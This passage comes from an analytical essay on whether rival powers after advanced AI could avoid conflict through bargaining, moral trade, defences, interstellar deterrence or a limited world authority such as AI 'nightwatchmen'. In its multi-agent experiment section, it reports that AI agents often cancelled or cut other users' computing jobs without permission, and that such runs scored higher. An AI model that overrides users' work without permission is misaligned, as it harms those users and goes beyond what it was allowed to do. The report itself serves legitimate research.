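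The table shows what happens as one side gains an advantage. The last column gives the share of all resources that would be left to bargain over after each side received the minimum it would accept.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Share left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

A leading power would accept an even split as long as its chance of winning was below about 92%. But both sides lose by waiting. Suppose the odds are even today, and everyone expects next year's research to give one side a 90% chance of winning. Whichever side that is, the gain from a deal will fall from 98% of the resources to 60%.

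Most of this gain comes from avoiding risk, and little or none comes from avoiding conflict waste. There are about 10,000 units in total with or without the deal. A power that values every unit equally would be indifferent between sharing and gambling, because each gives it about 5,000 units on average. If the race destroyed a tenth of the prize, the gamble would be worth only about 4,500, and even this power would prefer to share. Assadi points out that people's tendency to value each additional unit of wealth less than the last is a fact about present human psychology, which might change.

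Enforcement is the other difficulty, because a power that became sure of winning would want to break the deal. Moorhouse suggests that the two sides could grow in step, so that neither became strong enough to defeat the other. Each could also install AI systems that would automatically retaliate against a breach, or damage their own side if it cheated. But each side would have to verify that the other's systems worked this way. The two could instead hand enforcement to a jointly built AI. Moorhouse is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, but more hopeful than not.

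A deal that expires after a set period is less frightening to sign than a permanent one. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have helped countries accept it before they knew what Antarctica was worth. But if both sides know they will renegotiate in 2050, each has a reason to spend the 2040s getting stronger, and the deal may collapse before it expires.

Even if a deal held, the division between the powers might remain dangerous. OscarD, a commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), worries that two independent powers spreading through space could fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a race. He would prefer the US and China to build one superintelligent AI together, with each country having some influence over its values. He thinks compromises are easier within one agent than between two,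 and that such an AI would also solve the enforcement problem. Another commenter replies that countries able to cooperate this closely should first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to build it safely.

OscarD's proposal would create a singleton, which would remove the rivalry. But a flaw in the AI's values would then affect everything, whereas two powers that shared the universe might make different mistakes. Moorhouse values a shared future partly for this reason. The choice between the proposals depends on whether the two powers could stay out of each other's territory once they had divided the stars.

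### Trade between people with different values

Powers with different goals can sometimes each get nearly everything they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes moral trade, an exchange that leaves each party better off by its own values. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar society in the Milky Way, while a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the majority takes our galaxy and the minority takes all the others, both can have a future close to the best they can imagine.

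Groups might also find something that both of them value. If one cares only about bliss and the other only about wisdom, they could divide the stars equally and each get half of what it wants. Or they could fill every star system with people who are both blissful and wise. If each group considered this society 90% as good as its ideal, both would get 90% of what they want instead of 50%.

Trade works less well between groups that each want as much as possible of something very specific. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship most but worship different gods. No single act of worship can satisfy both, so they may have less to trade with each other than either would have with an environmentalist.

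A singleton could allow moral trade as well, by giving its citizens secure property and letting them make contracts. It would be more likely to prevent trade if a few people with similar values controlled it, or if a majority banned things that only a minority cared about. Forethought lists both as obstacles to a very good future. Several independent powers are more likely to include someone with resources who holds any particular view, but they need credible contracts to benefit from their differences.

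### Threats could cancel the gains

The ability to make binding commitments also makes extortion easier. Someone could threaten to mistreat animals unless a person who cares about them pays. Carrying out even a small number of such threats could do enormous damage. Suppose powers devote 3% of all stars to carrying them out, and the suffering at each is 30 times as bad as an ordinary settled star is good. The other 97% of stars produce 97 units of value, and the threats subtract 90, leaving only 7. Trade would have to be extraordinarily beneficial to make up for this.

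Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. It recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires large sacrifices, but admits it has not looked into the problem deeply.

A ban on threats is harder to monitor than a limit on missiles, because a threat may be a few words or a hidden change to an AI system. A central authority could help by punishing anyone who carried out a threat. But Forethought doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would be stable. Groups that expected to profit from extortion would have a reason to oppose such a system.

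### An experiment with AI agents

Coordination can fail even when nobody is hostile. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks in which several users shared something scarce, using five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. In some runs, one agent coordinated for all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message each other.

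In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a single coordinator. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could communicate and 7% when they could not.

Much of the loss came from inaction. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Agents running this model and some others often cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without permission. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so respecting everyone's independence usually meant a lower score.

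Simple changes often helped. Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs strictly by value. Teams of 4 and 8 then did better than the coordinator, even when the leader could only give advice, but teams of 16 did not. In a second setting, four agents had to get software fixes tested and approved before a deadline. In a third, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic. The table gives the results for Opus 5 in these two settings.

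| Setting | Coordinator | Separate agents that could communicate | The same agents with the best remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes | 92% | 81% | 97%, with a leader and an agreed order of priority |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 95%, with common rules for every agent |

These results are less favourable to separate agents than they look, because the coordinators didn't receive the same extra instructions. For example, the coordinator of the computing budget was asked to do its best for everyone, while the team leader was told not to aim for equal shares. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from clearer priorities.

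Good rules sometimes mattered more than having a leader. Opus 5 agents that knew the priority order for the software fixes did about as well without a leader as with one. In the hardest of these scenarios, adding a leader without guidance reduced the team's score from 65% to 38%.

In the fourth setting, agents placed group orders and made bookings, but often did so before reading a message about what one user wanted. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts and let only a leader complete the order, 47% succeeded, compared with 46% when they changed nothing. When the system instead blocked every order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded.

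Experiments with small office tasks are very weak evidence about armed powers. The agents were told to follow their leader, and none of them could destroy the others or gain permanent control by cheating. A single coordinator could also read every user's request, while a world government would have to find out what billions of people wanted. The experiments suggest that agreements between well-meaning powers could fail through confusion and delay, and that a common procedure can sometimes fix this without a common ruler. But rival states would also need a reason to follow the procedure when breaking it could win them a war.

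## Can strong defences replace a central authority?

A treaty lasts only as long as each side has a reason to keep it, but strong defences can protect powers that don't trust each other at all. If neighbours could take very little from a country by force, they would gain little by arming against it, and the country could ignore most of what they did. This is called a defence advantage: holding something requires far fewer resources than taking it.

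### Guns and butter behind walls

In the guns-and-butter model, rivals could seize everything that anyone produced. Suppose instead that they can seize only a share σ of each other's butter, and the producer always keeps the rest.

A rival that moves one unit of resources from butter to guns still raises its share of the disputed butter by m·s(1 − s)/g, but now only σY is in dispute. The move also costs it more than before. Of the unit of butter it gives up, it would have kept the safe part, 1 − σ, and a share s of the rest. It stops adding arms when the gain equals the loss:

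m·s(1 − s)·σY / g = (1 − σ) + σs.

For n identical rivals, s is 1/n and Y is n(R − g), so

ratio of arms to production = g / (R − g) = σm(n − 1) / (n − σ(n − 1)).

If σ is 1, this is the earlier result. If m is 1, the share of all resources spent on arms simplifies to σ(n − 1)/n.

| Share that rivals can seize (σ) | Spent on arms by two rivals | Spent on arms by five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 80% |
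| 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 5% | 8% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4% |

Two rivals who can seize a twentieth of each other's output spend about as much on arms as the world does today.

Safe property reduces arming partly because there is less to win and partly because each rival has more reason to produce. When two rivals split half of all output evenly by custom, they still spend a third of their resources on arms. When half of each rival's own output is safe instead, they spend only a quarter, because each keeps that half rather than sharing it.

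A singleton that cost nothing to run would save everything that exposed rivals spend on arms. When m is 1, defences save a share 1 − σ of that spending, or 90% if σ is 0.1, before subtracting the cost of the defences themselves. In the table, each of two rivals has 100 units, and the defences are assumed to reduce σ to 0.1.

| | Cost of defences or policing | Spent on arms | Left for each rival |
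|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Cheap defences | 2 | 4.9 | 93.1 |
| Expensive defences | 20 | 4 | 76 |
| Singleton | 3 | 0 | 97 |

The cheap defences achieve 92% of the singleton's net saving, and the expensive ones achieve 55%. Defences that cost more than about 47 units would leave both rivals worse off than they would be with no defences.

Either rival can build defences without waiting for the other, whereas a rival that disarms alone ends up worse off. If only one of them had defences that reduced its own σ to 0.1, it would end up with about 103 units, before subtracting the resources used to build them, and the other would end up with about 47. The defended rival gets more than the 100 units it started with because it can still take from a neighbour that can take little back. Defences therefore keep the peace best when both sides have them, and can help an aggressor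 when only one side does.

### Attack and defence between the stars

Nobody has fought a war between star systems, so the case that defenders would have the advantage rests on physics and guesswork. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between two equally advanced civilizations, each controlling one of two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more matter and energy than the defender, and probably more than it could gain by winning. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, goes through the three weapons such an attacker might use.

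The first is a laser powered by many stars at once. The target gets no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. Wiblin puts the laser's possible power at 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. So the laser could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.

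*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned physics critique of Millidge, argues that he greatly underestimates how much a beam spreads. Infrared light from a mirror 1,000 km wide would spread to nearly 60 million km across by the time it reached the next galaxy. At the power Wiblin describes, the beam could still destroy a planet within a day.

The second weapon is a heavy projectile moving at nearly the speed of light. It can steer towards its target, but the light from its launch arrives first, so a defender who is watching has some warning.

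| Distance | Warning if it travels at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years (the nearest star) | 5.6 months | 15 days |
| 100 light-years | 11 years | 1 year |
| 2.5 million light-years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

The defender only needs to make the projectile miss. Pushing a million-tonne projectile 100 km off course in its last light-hour would take about 10²⁰ joules, according to the critique, which is much more than the gentle nudge Millidge has in mind. But the attacker would need about 10²⁶ joules to launch it at 90% of light speed, about a million times as much. Planets are harder to protect than small habitats, because the projectile would have to miss by thousands of kilometres.

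The third weapon, an invasion fleet, has to slow down when it arrives, which makes it visible for thousands of years. It then faces an enemy whose industry is all nearby.

These advantages depend on preparations that use a lot of resources. Wiblin's ideal defender takes its stars apart and spreads the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, so that attacking it would be, in Millidge's words, "like trying to punch holes in a fog". It also maintains sensors across the galaxy, dust fields to expose incoming projectiles, hidden weapons for retaliation, and patrols to destroy enemy machines that land and start copying themselves. Wiblin thinks a civilization of that size would easily have the resources for all this, but he mentions that scattered habitats use energy less efficiently than collectors built around stars. This loss would be conflict waste even if no attack ever came, and nobody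 has estimated how large it would be.

### What could favour attack

Millidge makes an exception for young civilizations that haven't prepared. Most of their people and industry would be in a few predictable places, so a surprise attack could destroy them with few resources. Settlers would be similarly vulnerable for some time after reaching a new star, and their nearest rivals might be only a few light-years away.

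Attackers may also be much stronger than defenders. According to the critique, Millidge assumes two equal sides, while unequal ones are more likely. If defence takes a twentieth of the resources that attack does, a power with more than twenty times its neighbour's resources can still win, and so can a large enough alliance.

Software and ideas could also favour attack, because they travel at the speed of light and don't have to slow down on arrival. A message that corrupted a system's computers or converted its people could get past any number of lasers. A power could block outside messages, but it would then lose the benefits of trade and shared science.

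Attackers may have their greatest advantage within our own solar system. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling the solar system would endanger humanity rather than protect it. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (Fenwick, 2022) explains that the Earth's strong gravity makes it easy to attack and hard to defend, and that colonists who learned to move asteroids could aim one at it. Deudney expects the colonies to grow apart in their values and even their bodies, which would make conflict more likely. He counts long-range nuclear missiles as space technology, so in his view the space age has already made people less safe.

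Deudney's argument also matters for what a world government could achieve. According to Crawford's (2022) review of *Dark Skies*, Deudney favours a federal world government with checks and balances. Without space colonies, such a government would have no outside enemies and so no need for large forces that could turn it into a tyranny. Once people settled other planets, it would be only one government among many. Deudney would therefore postpone settlement for at least several centuries.

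Crawford replies that the colonies could join the federation from the beginning. Messages cross the solar system in hours, much faster than they crossed the thirteen American states in 1787. He also doubts that anyone could stop settlement, given how many governments and companies already want it. Fenwick similarly criticises Deudney for saying too little about the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth.

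### Torres and Ćirković on war between the stars

The philosopher Torres, who drew on *Dark Skies* before its publication, extends the argument to other stars. In a 2018 Nautilus article, Torres predicts that settlers will evolve or redesign themselves into many species with different minds, languages and ideologies. These species will find it hard to understand each other, and some may doubt that others are conscious at all. They will face the security dilemma on a larger scale because, without trust, each will read its neighbours' defences as preparations for attack.

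Torres then considers two possible solutions, a common government and deterrence. A common government would act too slowly, since even a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would need about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light-years away. Deterrence would fail because a victim with a huge number of neighbours might not know which of them had attacked. Torres adds that defences have often lagged behind new weapons, and one short period of vulnerability could be fatal. Even a peaceful species might therefore strike first.

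Ćirković, who had earlier warned about the massive forces of expanding empires, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He thinks the defenders of a star system would have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate their forces. They could also destroy whatever the invaders had come to take. An invader would do better to look elsewhere, because even if people had settled 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended.

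He also doubts that anyone could build the galaxy-destroying weapons Torres mentions. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting 3,000 suns entirely into energy would release, and the process would last tens or hundreds of millions of years, which would give the victims plenty of time to prepare.

Ćirković's other main argument is that human aggression comes from natural selection, and he expects minds that can copy and redesign themselves to leave it behind. This is less convincing because conflict doesn't require aggression. The rivals in the contest model feel none, yet they arm whenever there is something to seize, and Powell's states attack because they can't rely on each other's promises. Ćirković accepts that different goals could cause conflict, but thinks it is up to Torres to show that they would lead to war.

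The philosopher John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), suggests that isolation would make war less likely. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and he asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. He also argues that if no government can rule across star systems, we can't rule out a catastrophic war, but it doesn't follow that one is likely. Torres sometimes conflates these two claims.

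Ćirković has the better argument about conquest over long distances. Torres's warning is more plausible for new colonies around neighbouring stars, and Deudney's for the solar system, where an attacker doesn't have to cross light-years of empty space. The undefended stars don't remove rivalry either, because powers that choose them over conquering each other's systems have a reason to race for them.

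### What defences can't stop

A strong defence advantage may make such races worse. If whoever reaches a star first can hold it permanently with little effort, arriving second is worth almost nothing. This is why Hanson's colonists burn resources to travel faster, and defences around settled systems do not slow them down. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) lists such races among the dangers that would remain even if every star system could defend itself perfectly.

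Forethought also lists cruelty, since a government could torture huge numbers of digital minds behind the same kind of defences that protected its peaceful neighbours. On Earth, armies have sometimes ended atrocities in other countries. If attack took a million times more resources than defence, outsiders could watch, refuse to trade or offer to pay the government to stop, but they could hardly ever invade.

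Wiblin suggests that a civilization that objects to what another is doing might achieve more by negotiation or trade than by war. But a willingness to make concessions invites extortion. Defences protect only what a civilization owns, so an extortionist could threaten strangers whom the civilization cares about in another galaxy. The victim couldn't reach those strangers, and the extortionist wouldn't need to fear invasion.

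In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), the philosopher Caleb Peppiatt argues that nobody should begin effectively irreversible space settlement, such as sending out self-copying probes, until people have demonstrated robust ways to limit the suffering it could cause.

Some weapons might also destroy everyone within reach, including their users. No armour would stop vacuum decay, and Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that someone with the best possible technology could trigger it deliberately. If it is possible, every independent star system would have to refrain from triggering it. Lukas, commenting on JordanStone's post about such dangers, is more optimistic. He thinks travel between stars is difficult enough that very capable AI will probably come first and have plenty of time to find solutions.

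### Who would enforce claims to territory?

Recognized claims could remove the reason to race for unclaimed resources. Suppose two powers divide the reachable galaxies before either launches a probe. If both keep to the division, neither gains by arriving early, and each can wait until it is ready and send slower probes that use fewer resources. Clear borders would also make it easier to tell a settler from an invader.

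Existing space law provides little to build on. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, and few countries have joined the Moon Agreement of 1979. Crawford would start by strengthening United Nations oversight under these treaties. The forum post *On owning galaxies* argues that today's property rights are unlikely to survive superintelligent AI, since many of the goals such an AI might have would lead it to wipe out humanity.

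A defence advantage makes these claims harder to enforce. If a squatter reaches your galaxy first and defence takes a twentieth of the resources that attack does, you would have to use more than twenty times as many resources as the squatter to get it back. Your neighbours might prefer to stay out of it, and Forethought points out that they might not hear of the theft for millions of years.

A distant court would have the same difficulty. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites Kohler's study of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. Kohler suggests that a government can hold together only if messages take no more than about three months each way and an army can arrive within about six. Mars is well within these limits, but a message to the nearest star would take at least 4.2 years. The limits come from empires run by people, though, and machines with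 fixed instructions might stay loyal over longer distances.

Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry its own enforcer, a superintelligent AI called the "nightwatchman", which would stay more powerful than anyone in the new colony. It would stop the colonists from seizing territory that belonged to others, and would let new probes leave only if they carried a nightwatchman too. Even the first fast probes would need nightwatchmen, because any sent later might never catch up with colonists who had left without one.

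Such a system has no capital, and its enforcers might be millions of light-years apart. But if they all follow one code and nobody can overpower them, they are a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Powers that wanted to avoid a singleton could inspect each other's probes before launch, while everyone still lived in one solar system. These inspections would protect the agreed borders only until the colonies could build probes of their own.

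## Could a world authority be limited to keeping the peace?

A limited singleton would hold a monopoly of force but let each society choose its own religion, economy and form of government. The nightwatchmen that Forethought would put on every probe are one version. Supporters hope a limited singleton would avoid most of the waste of conflict without letting one ruler decide how everyone lives.

### The least it would have to do

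A limited singleton would have to stop its members from attacking each other, police the most destructive weapons, settle claims to new territory, and prevent anyone from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. It would also need its own income. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, let Congress ask the states for money but gave it no way to make them pay. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010) describe in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* how each state had a reason to let the others pay. Rhode Island alone effectively blocked a proposed 5% tax on imports, because any change to the Articles required every state's consent.

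How limited the authority could be depends on the weapons it has to control. If the worst ones require large factories, inspectors can visit those and leave everyone else alone, but they may have to watch almost everybody if a few people can make such weapons in an ordinary laboratory. Preventing rivals from emerging could be just as intrusive, because the authority would need to know what AI systems its members were building.

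| Kind of conflict waste | How much a limited singleton would remove |
|---|---|
| Destruction in war | Nearly all, if it can defeat any attacker |
| Arms and deterrence | Most, though it needs forces of its own and members may keep some to resist it |
| Races for territory | Most, but only if it allocates claims before anyone sets out |
| Threats that someone carries out | Little, if the harm takes place inside the threatener's own borders |

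If an authority protected every owner but let whoever arrived first become the owner, it would make races worse, just as strong defences can. Threats are harder to deal with. A ruler who threatens to torture his own digital subjects unless a neighbour pays has not attacked the neighbour, so a strict peacekeeper would have no reason to step in.

### Nozick's minimal state

The philosopher Robert Nozick defends a government with very few powers in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He writes about a single society, but much of the argument also applies to the world. He imagines people who have rights but no government, and who pay private agencies to protect them. Most businesses can prosper without being the largest, but a protection agency's value to its customers depends on whether it is stronger than its rivals, as the encyclopedia entry *Minimal State* explains. Customers therefore move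 to the strongest agency until it dominates the territory.

The dominant agency then forbids outsiders to punish its customers by methods it considers unreliable. Nozick calls the result an ultraminimal state, which has a monopoly of force but protects only people who pay. The ban leaves outsiders less able to defend themselves, so the agency owes them compensation, and the cheapest way to provide it is to protect them too. The agency becomes a minimal state when it does this. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick thought he had to show that each of these steps was morally legitimate.

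By the same reasoning, a group of nuclear powers that disarmed every other country would owe those countries protection. Bader argues in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state* that such a monopoly can be justified even if citizens have no duty to obey it. A world peacekeeper might then be legitimate without the consent of every country. But Nozick's agencies grow because customers choose them, and world powers have usually grown more like the lords in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, who fight over subjects who can't leave.

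The last part of Nozick's book describes what people could do under a minimal state. He sees no reason to expect one community to be ideal for everyone, because people differ so much. He proposes a framework in which "alternative visions of the good" (as quoted by the Fraser Institute) can exist side by side. A community could be communist or strictly religious, as long as people were free to leave it.

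American banking shows how a common peace can support useful experiments. In 1800, most states sold a few bank charters and shared the monopoly profits. Massachusetts gradually opened banking to newcomers and taxed their capital instead. By the early 1830s, it had more banks than any other state, and New York and many others copied it. Mittal and colleagues think a central government that controlled banking would have had little incentive to change the original system.

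Nozick's framework needs a central authority to stop communities from invading each other and to settle their disputes. He sets aside the problem of controlling an authority strong enough to do this, because he has nothing to add to what others have written about federations and checks and balances.

### Deudney's union without a master

This problem is central to Deudney's book *Bounding Power* (2007), which argues that people need protection both from anarchy, in which nobody restrains violence, and from hierarchy, in which nobody restrains the ruler. John Locke made the second point in the seventeenth century, writing that a person is worse off facing one man who commands 100,000 others than facing 100,000 separate men.

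Deudney calls an order that avoids both dangers a "negarchy". Its members are bound together closely enough to prevent war among them, but each can block the others and the centre. His main example is the United States before the Civil War, which he analyses in *The Philadelphian System* (1995). The union was not a state in the full sense, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, but its member states weren't fully independent either.

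The constitution of 1787 sharply limited the states' ability to threaten each other, so Mittal and colleagues describe it as partly a mutual security pact. But the states kept part-time militias, which they trained and whose officers they appointed. Congress could call out the militias, and the president then commanded them. Daus-Haberle (2021) argues that this arrangement gave Congress, the states and the people substantial checks on the president's power to make war. According to the Mises Institute's *Breaking Away*, a pro-secession book, early Congresses opposed raising the professional army much above 1,000 men.

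Peace between the states lasted for more than 70 years, and it depended largely on a balance between states that allowed slavery and states that didn't. There were eight of each by 1796, and since every state had two senators, either side could block a national law. Congress usually admitted new states in pairs to preserve the balance. The Compromise of 1820, for example, paired Missouri, a slave state, with Maine, a free one.

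This worked only while both sides could expand at the same pace. California joined as a free state in 1850 with no slave state to match it. Minnesota and Oregon followed, leaving 18 free states and 15 slave states by 1859. The South had lost its veto and saw little prospect of regaining it, and civil war began in 1861. In Deudney's view, the war ended the Philadelphian system. Mittal and colleagues don't regard the war as a failure of the constitution itself, because the two sides wanted incompatible kinds of union. That seems too generous, since a security pact is meant to keep the peace between members who disagree.

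A union spreading through space could easily repeat this failure, because new territory would keep upsetting the balance. If every settled star system received a vote, rival blocs would race to settle stars to win votes, and the constitution would have created another kind of waste from conflict. Fixed votes would avoid the race, but they would become less and less representative, as would the fixed votes proposed for an AGI project.

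Deudney believes a similar union could now cover the world. In his view, nuclear weapons deter great powers from attacking each other, and popular resistance makes conquest very difficult, so the centre wouldn't need overwhelming force. Countries could even give up their nuclear arsenals and rely on their ability to rebuild them. This would be cheaper, but it could be dangerous in a crisis. If one country could rebuild in three months and its rival needed six, the slower one would face a nuclear-armed rival for three months with no arsenal of its own.

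In a 2007 review in *The Long View*, John J. Reilly objects that a region nobody could conquer would also be impossible to govern. He also thinks Deudney relies too much on procedures. He writes that "the world is full of failed states with splendid constitutions," and argues that procedures work only if officials are reasonably honest and public-spirited.

### Keys, vetoes and fixed rules

One way to restrain a peacekeeper is to require several members to approve any use of force. Suppose five members each hold a key to its weapons, and each independently has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order and a 10% chance of refusing a justified one.

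| Keys needed | Chance that an abusive order succeeds | Chance that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five keys almost rules out abuse, but it would leave the victims of an attack without help about two times in five. Requiring only three looks much better, unless three of the keyholders belong to the same faction. Keys also don't prevent abuse if soldiers or machines will obey a commander who doesn't have them.

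Another approach is to have AI enforce fixed rules, as in the proposal for a jointly built enforcer, so that there would be no commander to bribe. But any set of rules will eventually face a case its founders didn't foresee, and someone has to decide what the rules mean. In *The Constitutional Politics of Slavery* (2012), Graber cites Mark Brandon's view that the American order broke down as North and South came to read the same constitution in incompatible ways. According to American Heritage, the American founders had left the boundary between federal and state power ambiguous, which helped them reach agreement. An AI enforcer would need a definite boundary, and members who had to settle one in advance might never sign.

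The rules limiting a world authority could allow amendments, but the approval threshold matters a great deal. Suppose each of 13 states has an independent 90% chance of approving a sensible amendment. If all 13 must agree, as under the US Articles of Confederation, the amendment has only about a 25% chance of passing. If three quarters is enough, as under the constitution that replaced the Articles, the chance is about 97%. But a lower threshold also makes it easier for a faction to remove the limits on the authority.

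### Expiry, exit and arms

A peacekeeper's powers could expire unless its members renewed them. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so a president who turned the army against Congress would soon have no lawful way to pay it. But useful powers can lapse too. If the peacekeeper's mandate came up for renewal every ten years, with a 95% chance of being renewed each time, it would have only about a 60% chance of lasting a century, and members might start rearming before it lapsed. It would be safer to let only particular powers expire, such as emergency surveillance, and to keep the ban on attacks permanent.

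The drawbacks of a right of exit depend on who leaves. A person who moves to another community doesn't take an army, and the chance of losing people can make governments behave better. Mittal and colleagues describe how American frontier states gave the vote to all white men partly to attract settlers, which pushed older states to drop their property requirements. Enslaved people couldn't move, so this competition didn't help them. Digital minds might be in the same position if their owners controlled the computers they ran on.

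If a whole member can leave, though, it can rearm, and its neighbours will want to rearm too. A limited singleton could therefore give every person a right to move, but it couldn't let members withdraw from its ban on war. Members would find the ban less frightening to accept if they had some other protection against the peacekeeper.

Nations might keep enough weapons to resist a world authority together. James Madison used this argument to defend the American constitution in *The Federalist*. He estimated that the country could support a regular army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, who would face nearly half a million armed citizens in the state militias.

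The peacekeeper's strength would have to stay within a range. Suppose ten members have one unit of force each, the peacekeeper has four, and the stronger side always wins. The peacekeeper can defeat any three members that attack the others, but any five members can defeat the peacekeeper. If one member grew to five units, the peacekeeper alone couldn't restrain it. If new technology made the peacekeeper's forces three times as effective, all ten members together couldn't resist. The members would also be paying for ten units of force that complete disarmament would eliminate.

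Strong defences would make it easier to keep a world authority limited to peacekeeping, because it could help a victim hold off an attack without being able to conquer anyone. But a member could use the same defences to keep out the authority's inspectors while it built forbidden weapons.

Armed members can also refuse to enforce laws that deserve enforcement. Deudney notes that when indebted farmers rebelled in Massachusetts in 1786, the state militia refused to suppress them. The rebellion increased support for a stronger central government.

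### Would minimal powers stay minimal?

A peacekeeper's powers are hard to limit in advance because its founders can't know what dangers it will face. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that a government needs the capacity to deal with future emergencies, and that because these have no limit, "it is impossible safely to limit that capacity." A peacekeeper could use the same argument to justify almost any new power.

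Emergency powers can accumulate even if the authority gives up part of them after each crisis. Suppose it raises its budget by 20% in each crisis and gives back half of the increase afterwards. After ten crises, its budget will be about 2.6 times its original size.

American history provides evidence on both sides. From 1790 to 1860, state and local governments spent more than $450 million on transport, while the federal government spent $60 million. Voters in most states didn't want to pay for a canal in another state, and the Constitution prevented Congress from taxing each state according to how much it would benefit. The states' conflicting interests kept federal spending low without a court having to limit it.

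War did much more to enlarge the central government. The Libertarian Institute's *War and the Growth of the American State in the 19th Century* cites research showing that the Civil War created a vast pension system, and describes how successive wars changed the country's finances and administration. Reilly recalls that H. G. Wells expected a world government to need no strong executive, since it would have no foreign wars. But an authority that polices dangerous technology would gain new duties whenever someone invented another dangerous technology.

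Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would expand its own powers as large human bureaucracies tend to. A machine could be built without ambition, though its human overseers might still be ambitious. The objection that a limited authority would expand is therefore strongest where people can give the machine new tasks.

### Would it protect atrocities?

A peacekeeper that never interfered inside its members' borders could make atrocities safer to commit. A neighbour that might otherwise invade to stop a massacre would be the aggressor if it did so, and the peacekeeper would have to defend the killers against it.

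The early United States did something similar. Its constitution gave slave states extra seats in Congress on account of the people they enslaved, and it left property law to the states. The federal government also helped enforce slavery, since an 1850 law required its officials to help capture people who had escaped. By 1860, almost four million people were enslaved. Lieberman (2025), in *The State, War-Making & Democratization in the United States*, observes that organized violence in American history has sometimes come from the federal government, sometimes targeted it, and sometimes continued while it stood by. A design that guards only against violence by the central government would leave people exposed to the other two kinds.

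Members could give the peacekeeper a short list of things that none of them may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick later described several layers of ethics, and thought that societies may enforce only the first, which consists of rights against interference. These rights would presumably rule out murder, slavery and torture. Nearly everyone could accept such a list in general terms, but members might disagree about whether it covered animals, children or digital minds. To enforce it, the peacekeeper would have to send inspectors to places that weapons inspectors had no reason to visit.

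The peacekeeper could instead defend only members that respected the list. It wouldn't have to invade a member that broke the rules, but it would no longer stop others from invading. This would keep the peacekeeper small, but it would give greedy neighbours a reason to make false claims of atrocities. Requiring a large majority of members to agree before protection lapsed would reduce that danger, but it would also delay intervention while people were dying.

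A world authority that keeps the peace but enforces no standards inside its members' borders could be worse than no authority for the people trapped there. Giving it some extra power to enforce a short list of standards, including a right to leave, seems worthwhile. Those standards would still not help minds that nobody outside those borders knew existed.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

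People who want a limited singleton may be describing the same world as people who want a decentralized order with strong rules. Bostrom's definition is broad enough to include a self-enforcing moral code, and under the EA Forum's entry on the concept, humanity need only behave roughly like a coherent agent. In the 1998 mailing-list message *Singleton and programming*, Bostrom wrote that his idea had more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind. He therefore considered Hanson's wasteful race into space incompatible with a singleton.

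Suppose ten powers follow a code that requires them to stop trading with any power that attacks another, and with any power that keeps trading with the attacker. A successful attack is worth 20 units, and each lost trading partner costs 3. An attacker that loses all nine partners is 7 units worse off, so nobody attacks. The code would still work if two of the nine ignored it, but not if three did.

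This world has no ruler but reliably prevents war, so two people could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is a singleton.

The choice of name doesn't settle who can change the rules or who can resist them.

| Arrangement | Who can change the rules | Who can resist |
|---|---|---|
| World assembly with the only army | The majority that its constitution requires | Almost nobody, unless soldiers refuse orders |
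| AI that enforces fixed rules | Nobody, or whoever the rules name | Nobody, if it works as designed |
| Deudney's union | Members, if enough of them agree | A large enough group of members |
| Self-enforcing code | Its followers, if enough of them switch together | A group too large for the rest to punish |

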